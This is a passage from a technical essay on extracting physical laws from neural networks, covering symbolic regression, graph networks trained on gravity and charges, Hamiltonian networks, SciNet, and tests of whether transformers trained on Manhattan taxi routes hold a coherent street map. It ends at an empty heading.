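A worked example in SymbolicRegression.jl's *Searching with template expressions* is closer to mechanics. A charged particle moves through a magnetic field and experiences drag. The data give the total force in 1,000 simulated experiments, but not the two separate forces. The template specifies that the field depends only on time, that the drag coefficient depends only on temperature, and how they combine with the velocity. The search must find the formulas for both. A template can thus split a known total into unknown contributions, as a graph network's messages do. The tutorial sets up the search but shows no recovered equation. The drag formula would be hard to recover in any case, because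 the true coefficient varies as the square root of the temperature and the temperatures span only half a degree near 298 kelvin. The coefficient therefore changes by less than 0.1%, and a constant would fit almost perfectly.

There is better evidence from materials science. In *Developing computationally efficient potential models by genetic programming*, Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues searched directly for formulas for the energy of a group of atoms. Their search could use ordinary arithmetic and an operator that sums a function of distance over an atom's neighbors. It rediscovered two known models, the Lennard-Jones potential and the Sutton–Chen model, from data generated with them. Lennard-Jones is a plain sum over pairs. Sutton–Chen also takes the square root of a sum over neighbors, so it has one unknown function inside another, as in the counting argument. These searches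 fitted energies, so they don't repeat the 6-body test, but they suggest that eureqa failed there mostly because it lacked the structure and the distances.

Researchers use similar constraints in biology. *SysBio-SR* (2026), a benchmark of symbolic regression on biological systems, describes a method called SISR, which uses the same formula for a chemical reaction's rate in every equation the reaction affects.

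A fair comparison would give both methods the same template, the same precomputed distances and the same computing time. It should also use worse data, because the graph networks were trained on exact accelerations and known masses, which real measurements seldom provide.

If only positions are available, one can estimate an acceleration from three successive readings a time h apart:

(x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)) / h²

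If positions are sampled at intervals of h, independent errors of typical size s in them produce errors of about 2.4s/h² in the estimated acceleration. With s = 0.001 and h = 0.01, that is about 24. These errors affect both routes, and it isn't obvious that a network handles them better. Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, tested a mild case with three simulated particles and noise-free positions. They estimated accelerations from the positions with an error of 0.7% and trained a network on those estimates. The network's forces were off by 2.1%, so it added more error than it removed.

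Hidden variables, such as unknown masses, are another complication. SymbolicRegression.jl's *Parametrized Template Expressions* shows a direct search that fits unknown constants along with the formula. Its example has 200 data points in two classes, each with its own unknown phase shift. If each body were treated as a class, a fitted constant could represent its mass. However, the example has almost no noise, and its data already include the class labels.

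### What SINDy and AI Feynman need to know

Other direct methods avoid an open-ended search by requiring more information in advance. In 2016, Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). The user supplies measurements of the state over time, the rates of change, and a library of terms that might appear in the equations. SINDy models each rate of change as a weighted sum of the library terms, then fits the weights to the data while setting as many as possible to zero.

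The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, shows how this works. With typical constants, its equations are

x' = 10(y − x)

y' = x(28 − z) − y

z' = xy − 2.7z

A library of all products of up to two variables has ten terms: 1, x, y, z, x², y², z², xy, xz and yz. The three equations therefore have 30 possible weights, of which only seven are nonzero.

SINDy fits its weights quickly, but it can't return a term outside its library. For a planet orbiting a sun at a known position, SINDy could pick out x/r³ from a library of x/r, x/r², x/r³ and x/r⁴. If the true power fell between two entries, it could only return a mixture of terms. Tan and colleagues contrast this with PySR, which needs only a set of operators and a limit on complexity. But a SINDy library can also contain sums over pairs, one for each power of the distance. SINDy would then need to fit only a few weights for the 6-body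 problem, provided the user had included the right power.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, starts from the units of the variables. Suppose the unknown is the gravitational force between two bodies, and the inputs are G, m₁, m₂ and r. For the units to work out, the answer must have the form

F = (G m₁² / r²) h(m₂/m₁)

Only h remains to be found, and the right answer is h(u) = u. This is less impressive than it looks, because the units of G, m³/(kg·s²), already imply the inverse square. Supplying G with its units therefore supplies most of the law. The variables in the simulations of Cranmer and colleagues have no units, so this step would contribute nothing there.

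AI Feynman also trains a neural network on the data and uses it to test for symmetry and separability, as *SysBio-SR* notes. If adding the same amount to two inputs never changes the output, only their difference matters, so the program can replace the two variables with one. If the function is a product of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y, the program can search for each part separately. The network supplies the values these tests need at points missing from the data, and AI Feynman uses it only to simplify the problem. Cranmer and colleagues mention AI Feynman as a possible replacement for eureqa, but say it could not fit the constants their tasks required.

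### Ten observations and a known equation

Tan and colleagues give another reason for using a network, which is that it can generate extra data. Their example is a physics-informed network, trained both to match observations and to satisfy a differential equation that the researchers already know. In one test, the network predicts the temperature u of a bar at position x and time t, which obeys

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

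The bar starts with the temperature profile sin(πx), and its ends stay at zero. Training penalizes errors on ten observations, violations of the equation at the same ten points, and departures from the starting and end conditions. It also adjusts α, whose true value is 0.2. The researchers then ran the trained network at 5,000 random points and gave the results to PySR, which returned

sin(3.144x) e^(−1.981t)

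This is very close to the exact solution, sin(πx) e^(−1.974t). A similar test on a traveling wave recovered the wave speed, 0.670, to three digits. Ordinary networks of the same size, trained on the same ten points, made much worse predictions.

Tan and colleagues conclude that going through a physics-informed network has an advantage over regression on the ten points alone, but they did not run that regression. The information in the 5,000 extra points comes mostly from the differential equation. In the heat example, only α is unknown once the form of the equation and the starting and end conditions are given, and one accurate reading inside the bar after the start would determine it. A direct search could use the same knowledge. For a candidate of the form sin(ax) e^(−bt), the starting profile requires a = π and the heat equation requires b = αa². The network is a convenient way to combine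 an equation with data, but Tan and colleagues haven't shown that it is necessary.

In a third test, on a damped oscillator, the researchers built in the equation's constants as well, so the network was solving a known equation. The exact solution is close to e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.10), and PySR returned e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t), without the phase shift of 0.10. The reported formulas all have complexity 13, and including the shift would have raised this one to at least 15. The lower frequency partly compensates for the missing shift, so the limit on complexity probably affected both the frequency and the phase shift.

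### A law of the data or a description of the network

These comparisons all assume that the goal is to find the law behind the data. For that goal, a direct search that succeeds is as good as distillation, and simpler. But a direct search can't test what a network has learned, because it uses only the simulator's records and would return the same equation whatever the network had learned. A distilled formula is meant to describe the network, so it has to match the network even where the network is wrong.

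The preference for short formulas can hide a network's errors. Suppose a network's message equals the true force plus a small, irregular error. Describing the error would take many extra symbols and improve the fit only slightly, so the search is likely to return the true force alone. This would suit a physicist, but not someone checking the network for safety, because the error might become large in unusual situations that the sample hardly covers.

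Kalabalık and colleagues ran some of the checks that can reveal this. Their network computes the potential energy of three particles. The true law was the Axilrod–Teller energy, which depends on the shape of the triangle the particles form:

V = (1 + 3 cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃) / (r₁₂ r₂₃ r₃₁)³

Kalabalık and colleagues first ran PySR on values from the exact law, and it returned the law, so the search could find it. They then ran the same search on the network's outputs. It returned the law with a coefficient of about 1.0, plus a constant that doesn't affect the forces and a small extra term, 0.007(r₂₃ + r₃₁). The true law treats the three distances alike, but the extra term leaves out r₁₂. The team traces this to the network, which is only approximately symmetric between the particles, so in this case distillation did pick up a flaw in the network.

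The full formula matched the network with an R² of about 1.0, while its main terms matched the true law with an R² of about 0.98. Reporting both figures is good practice, but R² can miss small terms. The extra term is typically about 1% of the energy, yet removing it left R² unchanged to five decimal places, because the energy is enormous when the particles are close together and those cases dominate the score. Comparing the formula with the network separately at each range of distances would be more informative.

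A network can also miss part of the law. In another experiment, Kalabalık and colleagues added a Lennard-Jones force between each pair of particles and set the three-body force to a strength realistic for argon. The three-body force contributed a median acceleration of 0.009, which is smaller than the median error of 0.045 for a network trained on the pair forces alone. A network trained on both forces did not learn the three-body part. When the researchers supplied the exact pair force, the error fell to 0.00011. A formula that correctly described the network trained on both forces would therefore omit a force that is present in the data.

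Tan and colleagues distilled a network trained on the Lorenz system after mixing its three variables into ten. Replacing the network's central part with formulas raised the mean squared error on test data from 8.2 to 15.7. Both errors are tiny compared with the data's variance of about 8,600, but the increase shows that the formulas don't reproduce the network exactly. The formulas also differ from the network in predicting new trajectories better. Two of the three formulas contain products of three variables, although the true equations have products of at most two and the linear mixing can't change that. The extra products must come from errors in either the network or the search for formulas, and only comparing the formulas directly with the network would show which.

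The selection rule can also favor the errors. Tan and colleagues applied PySR to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on four arithmetic tasks. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct formula was on PySR's list of candidates, but the score favored a more complicated one. For multiplying x₀ by x₁, it chose

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues infer that the model is mostly right but makes systematic errors. That may be true, but this formula is weak evidence for it. The sine of a whole number varies irregularly from one number to the next, and the fraction is large only for the few values of x₀ that bring its denominator close to zero. The search may have fitted only a handful of large mistakes. Asking the model new questions with those values of x₀ would show whether the errors are systematic.

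With a simulator, researchers could run a stronger check by training a network on a deliberately altered law, such as a force that falls off as 1/r^2.1, and seeing whether distillation returns 2.1 or the more familiar 2. The search settings Tan and colleagues used for the force laws would probably fail this test, because they included no power operator and allowed exponentials and logarithms only of a single variable or constant. The search could build r³ by multiplication but had no direct way to write r^3.1, so it could easily have returned the textbook law even if the network had learned a slightly wrong exponent.

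## How much physics has to be built into the network?

The graph networks that Cranmer and colleagues trained on simulated forces started with a lot of help. They received every body's mass and charge, and their design already treated motion as a sum of contributions from pairs of bodies. One way to judge how much of the law was there before training is to list what the researchers assumed and what they found in each experiment.

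### Weighing the planets

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of solar-system motion without giving it the bodies' masses. The network learned the masses during training, along with its other parameters. The data covered 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals.

For every pair, a small network takes the separation between the bodies and their two adjustable masses, and it returns a force Fᵢⱼ. The program sets the force on the other body to −Fᵢⱼ, which is Newton's third law. It then adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's mass, which is Newton's second law:

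aᵢ = (Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ) / mᵢ

Training compares these accelerations with the ones in the data and adjusts the force network and the masses together. The sun's mass stays fixed at 1 because orbits determine masses only relative to one another.

The design also uses translational and rotational symmetry. The network received only the separations between bodies, so the position of the solar system as a whole couldn't affect its output. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system at random in every training step, which encourages the network to treat all directions alike but doesn't guarantee it. The network received the logarithm of the distance and returned the logarithm of the force. In logarithms, an inverse-square law is a straight line with slope −2, which is about the easiest thing for a network to learn. They acknowledge that such choices made the learning easier.

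They then gave PySR the learned masses, the separations and the network's forces for 500 pairs of bodies. PySR tried over a hundred million formulas built from the four arithmetic operations, and Newton's law of gravitation got the highest score. They also used each of the leading formulas to predict the orbits over the three years after the training data, and Newton's law had the lowest error. In an earlier version of the work, *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021), the learned value of G was about 3% too low.

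The learned masses are less accurate than the reported figures suggest. Lemos and colleagues give a mean error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when they replaced the force network with the formula and refitted the masses. These are almost certainly errors in the logarithm of the mass. In the 2021 version, which lists the learned masses, the average error is about 10% on the logarithmic scale, but Venus is some 10,000 times too light and Saturn's moon Phoebe some 90,000 times too heavy. Just over half of the 30 masses are within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. Even after refitting, a 1.6% average error in the logarithm would put a typical moon's mass off by roughly 40%.

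The worst errors are in the masses of bodies that pull only weakly on others. A light body's mass cancels out of its own orbit, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on other things. Venus has no moon, and even at its closest it pulls on the earth with about 0.003% of the sun's force. The network's accelerations were typically off by a few percent, which would hide a pull that small. An exact formula leaves much smaller errors, which is probably why refitting helped so much.

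The data that Lemos and colleagues used, which they describe as real observations, are calculated positions from HORIZONS, NASA's online ephemeris system. Astronomers fit a model of solar-system motion, which includes gravity, to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, then use the model to calculate positions for any time. The data even include positions for Neptune's moon Proteus from 1980 onward, although nobody knew of Proteus until the Voyager 2 spacecraft photographed it in 1989. The force law was therefore in the data much as it is in a simulation. The experiment is a good test of inferring unknown masses of very different sizes, but it doesn't show that the method would work on raw measurements.

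### What the second and third laws contribute

In the 2021 version, Lemos and colleagues also tried removing the second law, replacing the division by mass with a second learned network, as in the 2020 experiments. The network fitted the data about as well as before, but the adjustable numbers no longer resembled masses, and symbolic regression no longer recovered the law. If nothing fixes what the adjustable number means, it could end up as, say, the cube root of the mass, with the first network computing some unusual function of it and the second correcting for that. They report this test in only a few sentences, without figures, but it is the most direct evidence here that an assumption can greatly affect whether a law is recovered while hardly affecting prediction.

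With all the assumptions in place, not much of the law remains open. A force that depends on one arrow (the separation) and some plain numbers has to point along that arrow, if it has no preferred direction in space. The data show that everything at distance r from body j accelerates toward it equally. Call that acceleration hⱼ(r). By the second law, the force on body i is then mᵢhⱼ(r). By the third law, the force on j has the same size, so

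mᵢhⱼ(r) = mⱼhᵢ(r)

Dividing by mᵢmⱼ shows that hⱼ(r)/mⱼ is the same function for every body. If we call this function k(r), the force is mᵢmⱼk(r). The product of the masses therefore follows from the third law and one regularity in the data, whereas the 2020 networks did not produce it for gravity. The function k and the 30 masses still had to be determined from the data.

### Hidden masses and a poor forecast

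Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, applied the same idea to large numbers of simulated particles. One simulation had 960 particles in a plane, with 16 different masses. The particles attracted each other by an inverse-square law, cut off at a distance of 0.3 to save computing time. The network had two adjustable numbers for each particle and had to learn the acceleration that one particle causes in another. It was built to add these accelerations up.

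After the network was trained on 2,000 time steps, PySR recovered the m/r² law from it. Allier and colleagues removed outliers and then fitted a straight line to the masses in the extracted formulas against the true masses, which gave a slope of 1.01 and an R² of 1.00. In a second simulation, where the masses varied continuously, the slope and R² were both 1.00, with one outlier.

Yet the network predicted the positions of individual particles poorly. When Allier and colleagues ran it forward from new starting positions, the typical error in a particle's position reached about 1.0, more than three times the range of the force. They still could not tell the predicted motion of the particles as a group from the true motion by eye.

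Both results make sense together because systems like this magnify small errors. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, give the usual estimate: a small error ε grows after a time T to about

ε e^(λT)

where λ measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. Suppose errors double every 50 steps. Over 2,000 steps they double 40 times, which multiplies them by about a trillion. Even a simulator that used the exact law would then go wrong if its starting positions were off by a trillionth. Symbolic regression avoids this problem because it uses the network's output for single pairs at single moments, where errors have had no time to grow, and it fits one formula to many such pairs.

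Long-range forecasts, good or poor, are therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned the force law. The Keplerian model, for example, forecast well without it. The solar-system experiment showed a milder mismatch between forecasts and learned law. The network's predicted orbits drifted off after several months, but the formula extracted from it gave better orbits. With refitted masses, that formula did as well as Newton's law with the true masses.

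Allier and colleagues also tried particles with hidden charges of −1, 1 and 2. PySR recovered the inverse-square law and a number for the strength of each interaction. To recover the charges, which they did to within 0.02, the researchers had to assume that each strength was the product of two charges. These products do not determine the overall sign, because charges of 1, −1 and −2 would give the same forces.

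The method had less success with boids, simulated birds that steer toward their neighbors, match their velocity and avoid crowding them. The network sorted 1,792 boids into their 16 types almost perfectly, but symbolic regression did not recover the rule. The researchers could fit most of the rule's constants well when they supplied the correct formula, but this meant assuming the form of the law instead of discovering it.

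The gravity results held up when the researchers multiplied the target accelerations by random factors with a spread of 40%. They got much worse when particles were missing from the training data, although the recovered exponent was still accurate. This is to be expected because the design models all motion as the result of pulls between the particles in its data, so a missing particle's pull has to be fitted as if it came from the others.

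### Networks that output an energy

Researchers can also build a formulation of mechanics into the network. A Hamiltonian network takes the positions q and momenta p and outputs one number, H, which plays the role of the total energy. The program differentiates H to get the rates at which q and p change, as in the Hamiltonian account of the spring. Training adjusts the network until these rates match the data. The learned energy can't change along a predicted path, because its rate of change is (∂H/∂q)q' + (∂H/∂p)p', and the terms cancel when we substitute q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q.

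A Lagrangian network outputs the Lagrangian L and works with velocities instead of momenta. For one position x with velocity v, the acceleration is

a = (∂L/∂x − v ∂²L/∂x∂v) / (∂²L/∂v²)

With the spring's L = mv²/2 − kx²/2, this gives the correct acceleration, −kx/m. Kalabalık and colleagues trained a network of this kind on three-particle forces.

An energy for a whole system is hard to turn into a formula, since it depends on every particle at once. Cranmer and colleagues therefore split it up in what they called a flattened Hamiltonian graph network. One small network computes an energy for each particle, another computes an energy for each pair, and the total is their sum. A pair's energy is a single number, so there is no message size to choose. For simulated charges, symbolic regression on the pair network gave

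0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

Only the first term depends on position, so the others disappear when the program differentiates with respect to position, and they have no effect on the motion. The first term has the form of the electric potential energy, q₁q₂/r. The charges were given as inputs, so the discovery consists of the 1/r dependence and the fact that the charges are multiplied together.

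Assuming that energy is conserved helps when the assumption is true. On springs in two dimensions, the flattened network's error was 0.016, compared with 0.045 for the L1 network from the same study. On damped springs, which lose energy, the flattened network no longer had an advantage, with an error of 0.35 compared with 0.30 for the L1 network.

### Which assumption does the work?

Hamiltonian networks often predict better than networks with no built-in physics, and the usual explanation is that they conserve energy. Gruver and colleagues examined the design's components to test this explanation. Their baseline was a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change of every part of the state, from which a standard solver computes the path. They tested both designs on simulated pendulums that conserve energy exactly, over time spans 20 times longer than those in training.

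Energy conservation did not explain the difference between the Hamiltonian network and the neural ODE. When their predicted paths were equally accurate, they violated conservation of the true energy equally. The Hamiltonian network does conserve its own learned energy, but training fits only the gradient of that energy to the data, and small errors in the gradient can add up to a large error in the energy itself.

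Gruver and colleagues next tested the symplectic property. In a symplectic system, a patch of possible states keeps its area as it moves and deforms, so trajectories cannot all funnel into one point or spread out from one. On ordinary spaces of positions and momenta, a system has this property exactly when some H generates its motion. They added a penalty to the neural ODE that pushed it toward the property without making it compute an H. The penalty had almost no effect on prediction, even where the network came close to being symplectic.

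Second-order structure did help. Velocity is by definition the rate of change of position, and forces directly change only velocity. A plain neural ODE has to learn both facts from data. When Gruver and colleagues built the first fact into the design, so that the network had to learn only the acceleration, the neural ODE performed nearly as well as the Hamiltonian network on many systems.

On systems described by angles, such as a chain of pendulums, the second-order neural ODE still did worse than a network that learns the energy. The equations for the pendulums' angular accelerations are long, while the expression for the energy is fairly short, and a network learns the shorter function more easily. For springs in ordinary coordinates, the accelerations and the energy are about equally complicated, and the second-order neural ODE did as well or slightly better.

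On simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with motors and contacts, Hamiltonian networks fitted even the training data poorly and predicted worse than plain neural ODEs. Second-order structure still helped on these robots, but a plain neural ODE did best on two of three further systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

Gruver and colleagues measured prediction and did not try to extract laws, so their ranking of assumptions may not apply to extraction. The solar-system test without Newton's second law suggests that it doesn't. All the graph networks above predict accelerations, so they already have the second-order structure. That structure was enough to fit the planets' motion well, but recovering the masses also required building in the division of force by mass.

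### A narrow bottleneck in place of mechanics

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, tried to assume much less. Their network, SciNet, has no forces, energies or pairs built in. An encoder compresses observations of a system into a few numbers, and a decoder uses only those numbers to answer a question about the system, such as where a particle will be at a later time. Training also pushes the stored numbers to be independent of one another. If the network answers well, the researchers compare the stored numbers with known physical quantities.

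For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency in one number and the damping in another, and left the spare ones unused. For measurements on quantum systems, the error dropped once the network could store two numbers for a single qubit and six for a pair, which is how many quantum theory requires for the kinds of state tested.

The best-known example involves Copernicus's sun-centered model of the solar system. SciNet received the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth and had to predict them for later weeks. It stored two numbers, and both turned out to be weighted sums of the angles of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun, although a sun-centered view had not been built into the network.

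Iten and colleagues gave their network more help than it seems. They allowed the stored numbers to change only by a constant amount at each step, and they simulated the planets on circular orbits at constant speed. The angles seen from the sun then advance steadily, as does any weighted sum of them, while the direction of Mars seen from the earth speeds up, slows down and sometimes reverses. The constant-step rule therefore nearly determined the answer. One of the two angles was also practically in the input, because the sun's direction from the earth is the opposite of the earth's direction from the sun. The real Mars runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind a steady pace, so its angle seen from the sun would not fit the rule exactly.

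*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024, revised 2025) relaxed the rule by letting the stored numbers follow a differential equation that a neural ODE learns. On the same simulated data, the network again stored weighted sums of the two angles, and the rates of change it learned were constant, so it learned steady motion without having it built in. Li and colleagues also used the results to set the number of stored quantities. They trained versions with one to four and chose two, because the error fell sharply from one to two and only slightly after that.

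Relaxing an assumption makes the answer less definite. If an angle φ advances at a steady rate ω, then u = φ³ also follows a differential equation, u' = 3ωu^(2/3), and a decoder could work from u just as well. Requiring the variable to advance in constant steps rules out u, but requiring only that it follow some differential equation does not. If the network learns φ rather than u, that must then be due to the training procedure, which doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues mention an earlier method, called Sir Isaac, that modeled gravity with a hidden variable and could determine that variable only up to an unknown power. In an appendix, Li and colleagues also try to separate mixed quantities by assuming that the true equations are second-order, which brings back the assumption that mattered most in Gruver and colleagues' results.

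Fu and colleagues relaxed a different assumption by having their network also learn the rule of motion. Liu and colleagues tried a weaker constraint on transformers, limiting how much of the past the model can use.

### What went in and what came out

| Experiment | Assumed or supplied | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cranmer and colleagues, bottleneck network | Sum over pairs, number of force components, masses, charges | How the force or acceleration depends on distance, mass and charge |
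| Cranmer and colleagues, flattened Hamiltonian network | Energy as a sum over particles and pairs, Hamilton's equations, masses, charges | Potential energy q₁q₂/r, up to a constant factor |
| Lemos and colleagues, solar system | Sum over pairs, no preferred place or direction, second and third laws, logarithmic scales | Force m₁m₂/r², the value of G, masses of bodies that noticeably pull on others |
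| Allier and colleagues, gravity | Accelerations as a sum over pairs, range of the force | Acceleration m/r², 16 masses |
| Allier and colleagues, charges | The same, and that strengths are products of charges | Force 1/r², charges up to a common sign |
| Iten and colleagues, sun and Mars | Two stored numbers, constant steps | Weighted sums of the angles seen from the sun |
| Li and colleagues, sun and Mars | Some differential equation | Two quantities, steady motion, weighted sums of the same angles |

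These networks learn the exponents from the simulation data, not from their designers. The bottleneck network of Cranmer and colleagues had the same design for every force, and it yielded a 1/r law, an inverse-square law or a spring law depending on which simulation it trained on. A design with one law built in would have given that law every time. The masses and charges in the later experiments are also real findings, because no one supplied them and many other values were possible.

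The skeptic is right about the framework, which assumes that motion comes from forces, that forces act between pairs of bodies, and that they add up. None of these experiments could have discovered that forces do not act between pairs. If a false assumption fits the data badly, as the Hamiltonian one did on the robots, the researchers will notice. But a force among three bodies at once can be weaker than the network's ordinary errors, as it was in the argon simulation of Kalabalık and colleagues, and a pairs-only network would then return a neat formula with no sign that something was missing. With the planets, removing a correct assumption did not noticeably worsen the fit. A good fit is therefore poor evidence for or against the framework's assumptions.

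Lemos and colleagues reply that no one, including scientists, can discover a theory without assuming something. Newton, for example, already had his laws of motion when he derived the force of gravity. This is a good defense of the method as a tool for physicists, who often have a framework they trust and lack only one function or a set of constants. It is less helpful to someone who wants to find out what a network has learned in a field without an agreed framework, because the assumptions that made the laws readable came from existing physics.

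Researchers could use a simulator to test how much it matters if the physics built into a network is wrong. They could generate orbits in which the two bodies of a pair pull on each other with unequal force, train a network that has Newton's third law built in, and see whether the error reveals the wrong assumption or adjustments to the masses compensate for it.

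## Does a model that gives correct directions have a map of the city?

The graph networks and energy networks above had part of their physics built in. A transformer has no component that stands for a force or an energy, so there is no obvious place in it to look for a law. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead compares what transformers predict after different histories. Its main example is taxi navigation in Manhattan, where the street map takes the place of the force law and the state is the taxi's current corner and its destination.

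### A street map as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives, for each state and each symbol, either the next state or a rejection. In a street map without destinations, the states are corners and the symbols are compass directions. In an example town with five corners, corners 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row from west to east, corner 4 is south of corner 1, and corner 5 is south of corner 2. Some streets are one-way.

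| Corner | Legal moves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | East to 2, south to 4 |
| 2 | East to 3, south to 5 |
| 3 | West to 2 |
| 4 | North to 1, east to 5 |
| 5 | West to 4 |

Two drivers start at corner 1. One goes east, then south, and the other goes south, then east. Both end up at corner 5, so any further sequence of moves is either legal for both or illegal for both.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, uses this to define a state. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is legal after both or illegal after both. The groups of equivalent histories are the states of the smallest automaton with the same legal sequences. Two routes therefore end in the same place exactly when the same continuations are possible from both. (If two corners had identical futures, the smallest automaton would merge them, but that doesn't happen in this town.)

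It can take more than one move to tell two corners apart. East and south are legal at both corners 1 and 2. But after going east, a driver who started at corner 1 can go east or south, while one who started at corner 2 can only go back west. Four sequences are legal from corner 1 and fail from corner 2 only at their last move: east-east, east-south, south-east and south-north. Vafa and colleagues call such a set the boundary between two states.

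### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

Earlier studies often checked whether a model's most likely next move was legal. A model that confused corners 1 and 2 would pass this check at both.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, based on the game Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for n disks, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but it still scores above 99% when n = 1,000. Each column can then hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states, and every move is legal in those states.

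A model that gave exactly the legal next moves after every possible history would have recovered the automaton, since a longer sequence is a chain of single moves. The Connect-4 example shows that a model can be almost perfect on single moves and still be far from recovering the automaton.

### Compression and distinction

A transformer gives every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each token in it a probability above 0.01.

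The compression test takes two routes that end in the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Suppose that in the five-corner town a model accepts west-north after the route east-south but not after south-east. It is treating corner 5 as two different places, so it scores 0 for this pair. The score is a precision, the share of differences in the model's output after the two routes that are real. Since there are no real differences here, the model scores 0 if its output differs at all and 1 if it doesn't. In practice, the researchers sample 30 complete continuations after one route and check every token of them after the other.

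The distinction test takes routes that end in different states. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really does separate the two states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right. Suppose a model accepts the following two-move continuations (E for east, and so on):

| Route ends at | Legal | Accepted by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corner 1 | EE, ES, SE, SN | EE, ES, SE, SS |
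| Corner 2 | EW, SW | EW, SW, EE |

The model's boundary is ES, SE and SS, because it accepts these only after the route to corner 1. ES and SE are correct but SS is illegal at both corners, so precision is 2/3. The true boundary is ES, SE, SN and EE. The model misses SN altogether and accepts EE after both routes, so recall is 1/2.

Both tests are necessary. A model that accepts everything never treats two routes differently, so it scores 1 on compression but 0 on distinction recall.

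### The taxi models

The Manhattan map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel separately. Each pair of intersection and destination is one state, which gives about 21 million states. A training example consists of an origin, a destination, the turns between them in eight compass directions, and an end marker.

Vafa and colleagues generated the routes artificially. For the first training set, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the shortest path between them, which gave 2.9 million routes. For the second, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic and recomputed the shortest paths for 50 different sets of delays, which gave 31 million "noisy" shortest paths. The third set has 91 million random walks and did not use the taxi data. Each walk starts at a random corner and takes random legal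 turns, and its destination is wherever it ends. The model trained on shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

The models produced valid routes between new pairs of origin and destination 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. The table compares the older checks (whether the model's top-ranked next move is legal, and whether a linear probe can read the current corner from the activations) with the new ones.

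| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three models score about the same on the older checks, but the random-walk model scores much higher on the new ones. Its lead probably comes from the variety of its training data. Shortest paths never double back or take a pointless turn, so they show only a few of the legal ways to reach or leave a corner. The random-walk model also had the most training data, but quantity doesn't explain its lead. The noisy-path model was the same size and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its 1.7 billion, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

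The distinction scores are somewhat unfair to the models trained on shortest paths. A navigator with a perfect map who always recommended the best route would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, so the test would treat those turns as unknown to them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same difficulty in chess, where training on strong games does not separate illegal moves from bad ones. But the perfect navigator would pass the compression test, because the best route from a corner doesn't depend on how one got there. The compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05 are therefore stronger evidence that these two models lack a map.

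### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues next tested the model with forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving the destination reachable within the 100-move limit. The table shows the share of rides that still followed legal streets to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
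| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

At the 1% detour rate, nearly every ride with even a single forced turn seems to have failed. The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of the rides would contain a detour, and about a third of the rides failed. The shortest-path model had never seen a route that goes the wrong way and recovers, so the detour test also tests extrapolation, but someone with a map would plan a new route from the new corner.

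### Drawing the model's map

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from each model. Their algorithm keeps the intersections in their true positions and draws the real street for each legal move. If a move is illegal, it draws a false street, choosing the one that makes the largest number of following moves legal, within limits on street length and the number of streets per intersection. The random-walk model's map has streets labeled northwest that head east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others.

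As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in some of them, so that the share of wrong routes matched the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so the model's errors are more than isolated wrong turns. However, the algorithm assumes that the model always tracks the taxi's position correctly, so it adds false streets to account for the errors. A model with a perfect map could produce the same impossible streets if it mistook the taxi's position and continued with moves that were legal from the mistaken position.

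### Othello and seating puzzles

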